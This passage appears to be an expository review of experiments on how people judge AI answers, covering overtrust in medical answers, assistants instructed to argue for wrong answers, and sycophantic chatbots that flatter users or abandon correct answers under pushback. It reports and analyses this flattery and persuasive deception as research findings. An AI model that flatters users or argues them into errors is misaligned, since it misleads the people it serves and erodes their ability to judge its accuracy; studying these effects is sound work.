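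In a further experiment, the researchers had the models open their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People responded strongly to these words, but the models used all three openings regardless of how probable they rated their answers, so the wording didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its own probabilities, by keeping only the estimates people had made for answers where the wording happened to match. Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models.

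That is good evidence that people can use an honest signal of doubt, but weaker evidence about a real product, because nobody in the experiment used an assistant that worked this way. Knowing that an answer is doubtful also doesn't tell people the right one, and participants' own answers didn't become more accurate.

### Medical advice that doctors doubted

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. By their combined ratings, 56% of the answers were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy.

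The researchers used 30 answers of each kind and 30 by HealthTap's doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

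Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers and slightly more of the high-accuracy ones. If a reader with these acceptance rates saw one answer of each kind, chose the one she accepted, and flipped a coin when she accepted both or neither, she would pick the better answer only 54% of the time.

The comparison with doctors got the most attention, but it is the least informative part of the study. HealthTap's doctors wrote in a hurry. One answer about taping fingers misspells "circulation" as "circulaiton", and another starts by repeating the patient's whole question. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. Six other physicians, who judged the answers without knowing their source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and GPT-3's. It was therefore more reasonable than it sounds for participants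 to rate a weak AI answer as highly as a doctor's.

"Low accuracy" is also a broad label. An answer could get it if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe", so 87% isn't the rate at which people believe medical falsehoods. The participants weren't patients either, and might have read more carefully if the symptoms had been their own.

### An assistant that argues its case

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations, in which an assistant can respond to doubts, rather than finished answers. The researchers wrote 30 hard two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts (students averaged 49%). Each student answered all of them and then discussed five with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They disclosed in the consent form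 that the study involved some deception, and in the instructions they warned students that "the advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically.

In one experiment, 128 students each had five conversations with an assistant and never learned which answers were right. Over the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer to a question they had felt unsure about. It persuaded 90% of the students for whom it had always been right, 88% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 89% of those for whom it had always been wrong. Students were no more likely to accept its fifth answer when that answer was right.

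In a parallel experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. This helped, but less than one might hope. Even among students who had seen the assistant get all four earlier questions wrong, 61% let it change their minds on the fifth. Across all the students, the assistant changed minds on the fifth question 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The students therefore showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on questions they felt unsure about.

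The third experiment, with 420 students, made the last question much easier to defend by using the one each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the question without having had any feedback, it still persuaded 38% of those it had advised well before and 48% of those it had misled, again a difference that could be chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%, which suggests the students could learn whether to trust the assistant, but only when they were told the correct answers.

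These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because a default model isn't told to win an argument and won't usually defend an answer that its own reasoning contradicts. The study is better evidence about what readers can detect than about how often assistants mislead them.

### With a search engine one click away

Because real users can look things up, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people use any source they liked while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. For each participant, the researchers randomly made three of these answers right and three wrong. A button opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

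The paper shows raw accuracy only in a chart, so the figures here are estimates based on its statistical models. A typical participant using the plainly worded version of the chatbot accepted about 75% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. Participants told right answers from wrong ones much better than in the medical study, and overrelied on the chatbot much less. But those who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one. When the chatbot was wrong, the typical participant answered correctly only about 15% of the time.

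Visiting ordinary websites didn't make participants more accurate, probably largely because the researchers had written the questions about facts on which online sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The study's answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages name Asian elephants, whose test came five years later and became more famous. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find a page that supported it. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Aslett and others in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news stories.

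People who consulted other AI tools scored higher, and the researchers suggest doing this as a strategy. But in their analysis, a given participant was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at such questions.

### Who checks, and when

In this experiment, whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether participants questioned it further, opened another AI tool or visited a website. Checking depended instead on the participant. 82 participants used ordinary websites to check all six answers, and 63 used them to check none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and one explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

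Participants also tended to reject the chatbot's answer, right or wrong, when they thought the question was too hard for it. They avoided some errors this way but missed some correct answers. Earlier work on which problems people expect to be hard for AI gives little reason to think these participants judged difficulty well.

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues recorded how people judge answers before deciding to check them. With Bing-Chat, 27 of the 30 participants relied on whether an answer seemed plausible or fitted what they already knew. One dismissed a claim about escaping Wi-Fi radiation because it felt unrealistic to her. Twelve judged the chatbot by the kind of source it cited, without assessing the sources themselves. A student lost trust in it because it offered news sites instead of scientific ones. Another participant said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave."

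All 30 participants asked the chatbot follow-up questions about the topic, but none asked what evidence supported a claim or what expertise its sources had, even though the researchers had shown them how to do this in an introductory session. They therefore relied mostly on whether an answer seemed plausible, which is a poor way to catch a false answer that sounds reasonable.

People who can't check an answer can still say they don't know, but AI advice seems to make them less likely to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer or decline each of six questions, with or without the option of consulting an AI. Those with AI advice declined less often, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate.

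### The pull of presentation

If people judge mostly by how an answer reads, changing its form should change their judgement even when the content stays the same. Psychologists expect this because people tend to treat *processing fluency*, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to call the easily read statements true. This can be a reasonable rule of thumb, because familiar statements are easy to take in and are often true, but it fails when a writer can make anything easy to read.

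*Style Over Substance* (2023), by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, was an early test with AI answers. Wu and Aji had a language model write deliberately flawed answers and asked people and other models to compare them. The judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. More recent experiments test different elements of style separately.

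Steyvers and colleagues had their models give the same answer with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and about 9 words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers' analysis treats as no difference.

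Longer explanations contain more reasons, so this doesn't test form alone. But the extra reasons should have helped readers tell good answers from bad ones, and they didn't. An experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) suggests why. Students who had no stake in a proposal agreed with it more when they read more arguments, even weak ones, while students whom the proposal would affect paid attention to whether the arguments were good. A user with a serious question may therefore be less impressed by length than a paid participant answering trivia questions, if she can judge the arguments.

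Jones and colleagues made a similar comparison in their third experiment. Some students received only a one-line message giving the assistant's answer, while others discussed the answer with the assistant. The students had started out confident in the right answer, and the assistant's answer was always wrong. Students changed 17% of their answers after the message and 42% after the conversation. Most of the changes in the conversation group therefore came from the assistant's arguments.

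In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the words "I am sure" raised participants' confidence whether or not the certainty was justified. The opposite problem arises when a model corrects a user's mistake too gently. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. The response contradicted the statement outright, only hinted at a problem, affirmed the statement before hinting at a problem, or simply affirmed it. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate.

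**Warmth.** Yazan and colleagues came closest to keeping the content of the answers the same. They had a model rewrite each plain answer in a friendly style, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer of more help at the end. They estimated from their statistical models that the friendly style raised a typical participant's acceptance of wrong answers from about 35% to 53%, and of right answers from about 75% to 85%.

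Warmth may make people more likely to accept a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. The researchers conclude that it does so specifically when the chatbot is wrong, because only that effect was statistically significant. But the effect for right answers was almost the same size and narrowly missed significance, so the first reading is simpler. The effect across all answers also fell just short of significance, so even this reading needs to be tested again. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

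The best evidence on technical wording predates chatbots and is mixed. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without a logically irrelevant phrase about brain scans. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the phrase, especially the bad ones. But Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) found that replacing plain words with needlessly long ones made readers think less of the author. Technical detail seems to impress readers when they can still follow the sentence around it, and chatbots are good at writing such sentences.

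A label, like style, can affect how much people trust an answer. Shekar and colleagues told another 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label made high-accuracy AI answers seem more trustworthy, but not low-accuracy ones. Readers may have noticed something wrong with the low-accuracy answers, or the difference could be due to chance, since the study made many comparisons.

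### Where non-experts do better

How well people tell right answers from wrong ones varies widely between experiments. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a reader with the stated acceptance rates would prefer the right answer when shown one right and one wrong answer, if she chooses at random whenever she would accept both or reject both.

| Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong or weak answers accepted | Prefers the right one |
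|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, questions students felt unsure about, with feedback | 76% | 82% | 47% |
| Shekar and colleagues, medical answers | 95% | 87% | 54% |
| Jones and colleagues, first conversation, questions students felt sure about | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| Yazan and colleagues, plain chatbot, search available (estimated) | 75% | 35% | 70% |

The two rows from Jones and colleagues involve the same kind of question and the same persuasive model, and differ mainly in what the students already knew. The first conversation was about a question on which the student had been very confident. The assistant changed the student's mind 84% of the time when the student was wrong, but only 57% of the time when the student was right. Knowledge seems to help people resist persuasion more than confidence alone does.

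Feeling knowledgeable about a topic helps much less than being knowledgeable. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic. With GPT-3.5, discrimination scores hardly differed between those who rated themselves above 50% (0.60) and the rest (0.58). In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew a topic agreed with the chatbot more, so they did worse when it was wrong. Participants who understood terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong.

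Even experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists in teaching checked an AI's assessments of classroom videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. By the same arithmetic as in the table, they would prefer the correct assessment in a pair about 67% of the time, which is better than most of the non-experts did. The experts seldom changed their own ratings, so noticing a problem didn't always lead them to act on it.

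For some tasks, a user can test an answer instead of relying on whether it sounds right. If a chatbot splits a restaurant bill, she can add up the shares. If it writes a program to rename her holiday photos, she can run it on a copy of the folder. These checks give her immediate feedback of the kind that cut the misleading assistant's success from 48% to 21% in Jones and colleagues' third experiment.

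Such tests cover only part of an answer. Adding up the shares won't show that the chatbot left out the service charge, and a program that works on 20 photos may overwrite two files with the same name in a folder of 2,000. A user can confirm that the code worked in the cases she tried, but it again takes someone who can read code to judge whether it will always work.

### Do better models make errors easier or harder to catch?

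Much of this evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. Physicians doubted GPT-3's answers 44% of the time, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately picked questions that their models often got wrong. People may not need to be as good at telling right answers from wrong ones when models make far fewer errors.

The objection is right about the total number of errors people accept. The table shows the results over 1,000 answers for a reader who accepts 95% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones, as in the medical study, assuming these rates stay the same as the model improves.

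| | Model right 56% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she accepts | 383 | 44 |
| Wrong answers she rejects | 57 | 6 or 7 |
| Right answers she rejects | 28 | 47 or 48 |
| Share of her rejections that are justified | 67% | 12% |

She is much better off with the more accurate model, but her scepticism is now nearly useless, because seven out of eight of her doubts are mistaken. If she finds this out, it would be sensible for her to stop doubting the model, and then she would catch none of its errors. That hardly matters for film trivia, but it matters a good deal if a few of the remaining 50 errors concern drug doses.

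People may also become worse at noticing errors as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI in high-stakes work, argues that they will, because human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This effect is well established in visual search. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among cluttered objects, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a chatbot's answer is a different task, so these results give reason to expect the same problem there but don't measure it.

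Models still make errors fairly often on some subjects. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, and the best got 83% right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each made decisions about 16 skin cases with help from a model that was right on roughly 86% of such questions. The physicians were more accurate overall with the model, but they also adopted some of its mistakes. A better model can make its users more accurate and also make them more likely to trust its errors.

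The 2026 experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 don't suggest that newer models' mistakes are easy to spot. They also can't show a trend, because their questions differed from those in the older studies and the researchers set how often the assistant was wrong. None of these experiments ran a proper test, which would use a current model and show people the same errors both among many correct answers and among few.

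For their experiment, Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions for which users of a public voting site had marked both competing models' answers as bad. By the time they tried these questions, newer models could answer most of them correctly. To find questions that models still got wrong, they had to write their own, about facts on which published sources disagree or are easy to misread. If models' remaining errors are mostly of that kind, they will be the errors that a user with a search engine is least likely to catch.

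## Experiments on agreement and flattery

People can usually tell whether an answer agrees with them, even when they can't tell whether it is right. If they reward agreement, an assistant can win their approval without being accurate. Researchers have tested this in conversations about quarrels, politics, tax bills and computer code. Their results seem to conflict, since people clearly preferred the more agreeable assistant in some experiments, while in others extra agreement made an assistant no more popular or even slightly less popular.

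### What people's choices rewarded in early training data

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 such pairs from a dataset released by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or closer to what the user already believed. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these labels, and it correctly predicted 71% of the choices held back for testing. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors that an answer would be chosen. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

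No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, other things being equal. But in the earlier example of two models that were right 90% and 85% of the time, a lean of 1.3 points towards the weaker model was enough to tie the vote. A six-point advantage for agreement would produce that lean if the weaker model were the more agreeable one in about a quarter of comparisons.

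Labels like these can't show that people chose an answer *because* it agreed with the user, so Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a language model wrote one answer that corrected and explained the mistake and another that defended it. To make the false answer persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that scored highest with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between the two answers.

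The workers usually chose the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They hadn't voiced these misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether they could spot a persuasive falsehood, not whether people like hearing their own mistakes repeated.

The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above the truthful explanation 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was a bare denial, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", the persuasive false answer scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. That result reflects the value of an explanation as much as the appeal of agreement.

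### Flattering assistants compared with critical ones

Later experiments let people discuss their own lives. The best known is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how readily 11 leading models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about lying, forging a signature and other harmful acts.

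The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a single reply. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved.

After the live chats, participants who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher, trusted its competence and integrity more by similar amounts, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

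Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" in their comments, even when it was only echoing them. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser more objective. These results show that people can mistake flattery for impartiality, but they don't show that people find a flattering adviser more impartial than a critical one.

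In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 participants discussed four political topics with chatbots that either validated their opinions or challenged them. People preferred the validating chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. The researchers found that participants enjoyed the flattering chatbots because they felt validated, but became more extreme and more certain in their views because the chatbots presented one-sided facts.

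Some people may knowingly choose an assistant for reasons other than accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. When participants were offered a choice of response styles, a majority picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. That is an understandable reason to choose an assistant after a family argument, but it isn't evidence that the assistant is accurate.

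Two details of Cheng and colleagues' design affect what their result means. First, they included no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have been avoiding criticism as much as seeking praise. Second, the flattering chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do, so the experiment in effect compared something close to a default model with an unusually critical one.

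The chatbot also had only one side of each real quarrel, and some participants may well have been in the right. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people approve of an adviser who takes their side, but much weaker evidence that they approve of one who is wrong.

### Default assistants compared with more flattering ones

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, the default and three with hidden instructions. The "objective" version had to stay respectful but put accuracy ahead of agreement and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. The mildly flattering version had to support the user and criticise gently. The strongly flattering version had to agree even at the expense of the facts.

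The researchers ran the four versions through standard tests. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to questions about common misconceptions and argued for a different answer. The researchers then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one version of the model. The last two rows of the table show how much higher participants rated each version than the objective one, on five-point scales.

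| | Objective | Default | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user in social situations | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Accuracy on neutral questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
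| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

The version that was most accurate when users pushed back was the least popular, and participants trusted it about half a point less than the default. But they didn't rate the flattering versions any higher than the default. The strongly flattering version gave up almost every correct answer when a user pushed back.

Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, which slightly overstates what their experiment showed. They measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The people who rated the objective version were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, so they never saw it get a fact right that the default got wrong. They may have disliked being contradicted on a matter of opinion but might still have welcomed a correction about a drug dose.

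The accuracy gap also appears only under pressure from the user, since all four versions were equally accurate on neutral questions. In a milder test, where the user only questioned a correct answer, the objective version wrongly changed it 4.2% of the time and the strongly flattering version 15.4%. If a user argued for a wrong answer on one question in twenty, a gap of 22 points on those questions would lower the default version's overall accuracy by only about one point, but all the lost answers would be ones where the user needed correcting.

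A second group of 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written. The objective version led them to add about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default, but the final emails were about equally good with all four versions. Objective feedback may add little when the task is a short complaint about noisy neighbours.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much larger experiment, in which 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, investing money and sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot that imitated ordinary ChatGPT, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

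Even the ordinary chatbot mostly raised considerations that supported the view the participant leaned toward (62%, compared with 77% for the more flattering version).

On five-point scales, participants rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny. By comparison, the same participants rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o. But with 10,000 conversations, the estimates are precise enough that the extra flattery is unlikely to have raised average ratings of usefulness or enjoyment at all.

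To check that their ordinary chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less flattering than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less flattering than the more flattering version. Among models released since 2024, newer ones were only slightly more flattering, and this trend could be due to chance.

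The experiment had no critical chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have preferred less flattery than the default chatbot gives. Its decisions were also mostly impersonal. Few people have much pride at stake in a stranger's tax bill, but someone who hopes to hear that a breakup wasn't her fault may want more flattery.

### Does approval level off?

The two sets of results are consistent if users' approval rises as an assistant becomes more agreeable, then levels off near the agreeableness of today's default assistants. If so, making a critical assistant more agreeable should raise approval, while making a default assistant more agreeable should raise it little or not at all.

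| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Approval of the more agreeable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Disapproving | About as affirming as commercial models | Higher |
| Rathje and colleagues | Challenging | Validating | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Default | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Mildly or strongly flattering | No detectable difference |
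| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | More flattering | Slightly lower |

The table fits the hypothesis, but the rows differ in much more than their starting point. The first two concern quarrels and politics, and the last mostly financial decisions. Perhaps people want more flattery about their conduct than about their investments. Naveed and Fain's experiment is the best answer to this objection, because it uses the same conversations and questions across the whole range from objective to strongly flattering. Approval rose by half a point or more between the objective version and the default, and then stopped rising.

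That experiment also has a weakness because its default version was already very flattering. When users said they liked a piece of work, the default's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than either flattering version's did. If participants could hardly tell the three versions apart in a short chat about plastics, their equal ratings don't prove that people don't want more flattery. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

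Conlon and Schwardmann's results help here because their extra flattery clearly changed what the chatbot told people, and their estimates are far more precise. The two experiments make a good case that approval levels off as flattery increases, at least for ordinary tasks and short conversations. None of these studies compared a default assistant with a more flattering one on a painful personal conflict, where the case for levelling off is weakest.

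If approval does level off near the defaults, the reason may be that companies have already adjusted their models to roughly the amount of validation that users like best, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Training on users' choices would tend to produce this result. The finding would then be less reassuring than it seems, because users would have stopped asking for more flattery because they already have enough.

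Average approval can also stay flat because users have opposite preferences. In one small study of students, one participant said that agreement made them suspicious and that a rude chatbot would be better, while another found a friendly chatbot encouraging. If half of users wanted more flattery and half wanted less, a company could add some without changing average approval much, but individual users would still gradually move to assistants that suited them.

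The flat part of the curve covers a large difference in accuracy. Naveed and Fain's default and strongly flattering versions were about equally popular, but under pressure the default version was right 60% of the time and the strongly flattering one 9%. A company relying on ratings like these wouldn't learn that its assistant had become much easier to push into error.

### Agreement and warmth

An assistant's tone can vary independently of whether it agrees with the user. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed agreement and tone together, so their results can't show which change made the objective version less popular. Other experiments have varied the two separately.

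Cheng and colleagues varied endorsement and warmth separately in one of their experiments with imagined conflicts. The 804 participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised their ratings of the reply's quality, their trust and their willingness to return. Warmth had no clear effect on any of these. Endorsement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the style was warm, which suggests that the combination seemed a little insincere.

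Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern when 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. Some versions kept presenting both sides, while others shifted to agree with the participant. Within each kind, some versions complimented the participant and others stayed neutral. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| | Kept giving both sides | Adopted the participant's view |
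|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

When a chatbot adopted the participant's view, it seemed less authentic if it was complimentary and more authentic if it was neutral. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun explains that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but a change of opinion in a neutral tone is "much harder to detect". This would help explain why approval levels off, because beyond a certain point people start to notice that the assistant is trying to please them.

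The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. The differences are less than half a point, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The experiment needs repeating with a stronger contrast in tone. Its result does agree with Cheng and colleagues' finding on integrity, which came from a different task and a larger sample.

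Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that agreement matters more than warmth, but Sun and Wang's experiment doesn't. In Sun and Wang's experiment, compliments seem to have raised trust by making the chatbot feel more like a person, and adopting the participant's view seems to have raised it by making people less irritated. So Naveed and Fain's objective version may have lost approval because it disagreed with people, because of its tone, or both. The earlier experiment with a friendly chatbot and a search engine doesn't show which, because it measured whether people accepted answers, not whether they liked the chatbot.

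One experiment did find that people accepted correction without rating the assistant lower for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs, each time with one of two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed students' mistaken ideas about the fault, and the other corrected them. The researchers kept the tone similar, so the correcting chatbot might praise an idea before pointing out what was wrong with it.

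Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program with the correcting chatbot and 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, with the agreeable one. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They gave the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives, and they thought they had improved the program more with it.

The equal ratings suggest that a friendly assistant can correct people without becoming unpopular, at least when the correction helps them finish a job and they can watch the program's scores change. They also suggest that people can make almost no progress with an assistant and still rate it as highly as a more helpful one. When the researchers asked about differences between the chatbots, 17 of the 24 students (71%) didn't mention agreement or anything like it. One student who did worse with the agreeable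 chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions.

Small samples make it hard for users to rank models by experience. Users may also notice a bad result but not count it against the model that caused it. For example, a student who blames herself for a chatbot's bad advice learns nothing about the chatbot.

With 24 students, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in the ratings. The gap in performance is probably larger than it would be with real products, because both chatbots received notes on each student's misconceptions from a second, hidden model that had been given the solutions. An ordinary assistant would have had to work out for itself that the student was wrong.

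People seem less forgiving when an assistant agrees with an obvious factual error. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study with 100 participants, people who used a model that agreed with factual mistakes relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards. Users may therefore approve of flattery only when they don't know the answer. If so, flattery has less effect on subjects they know well, but they have no such protection on subjects they ask about in order to learn.

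### When a flattering assistant still helps

Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict how talking to a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's decisions. Most (82%) expected it to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The ordinary chatbot instead left people who had started out leaning in opposite directions about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together than people who decided alone.

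The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer, such as calculating a tax bill. Their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people without one, probably because 38% of the considerations the chatbot raised still went against the user's leaning, and some of them were new to the user. A flattering chatbot can therefore still improve people's estimates by giving them information they lack, such as how tax bands work.

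More flattery removed most of this benefit. With the more flattering version, people's decisions moved no closer together than if they had decided alone. On tasks with a right answer, it reduced errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, though this difference was not always statistically clear, and it raised people's certainty more. People liked the more flattering version slightly less, and it was probably also the less accurate adviser, so approval weakly matched accuracy in this case.

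Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, got a much more discouraging result with a default model. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence, which was only that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how sure they were. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

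People often guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. If the chatbot then shows them 8, 10, 12, the guess seems confirmed. For illustration, suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20. There are 1,000 ordered ways to pick three even numbers, allowing repeats, and only eight of them go up by two each time. If a user assumes the chatbot picked its example at random from the sequences the rule allows, then 8, 10, 12 is 125 times as likely under her narrow rule (1 in 8) as under the true one (1 in 1,000). If she first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be 99% sure of the narrow one.

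Her arithmetic is right, but the chatbot chose the example to fit her guess, so she learns nothing about the rule from it. A truly random example would have refuted her guess 99% of the time.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let d₀ be the evidence a user starts with, and let p(h | d₀) be the probability she gives to a hypothesis h. Suppose she states a guess h*, choosing each hypothesis as often as its probability warrants. An impartial assistant would draw its next example, d₁, from what the true rule produces. A sycophantic one draws it from what h* would produce. If she updates her beliefs as though the assistant were impartial, then on average

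E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The average belief is the same before and after the example. In the invented case, half of the users would state the true rule and half the narrow one. After any number of examples, about half would still be wrong, but nearly all would be surer. This requires only that users not realise how the assistant picks its examples. They need not want to be right or ignore awkward evidence.

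In the experiment, 29.5% of participants found the rule when the chatbot showed them random even numbers. Only 5.9% found it with the default model, and a similar share, 8.4%, found it with a version instructed to confirm each guess. These last two versions also raised participants' confidence by about the same amount.

A version instructed to contradict each guess helped only 14.1% of participants, about half as many as the random numbers did. An assistant that opposes users still chooses its evidence based on their opinions. Evidence unrelated to participants' opinions helped them most, which is a reason not to treat the critical chatbots in other experiments as examples of accuracy.

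This conflicts less with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding than it seems to, because they compared a default assistant with no assistant, while Batista and Griffiths compared it with an impartial source of evidence. A default assistant can be more helpful than no assistant and still less helpful than impartial evidence. The tasks also differed. Someone estimating a tax bill lacks a method, which even an agreeable assistant can supply. Someone looking for a hidden rule needs examples that could prove her wrong, which an agreeable assistant is bad at offering. A woman who tells a chatbot that she has always been fine on ibuprofen, and asks whether that means it is safe for her, is closer to the second case.

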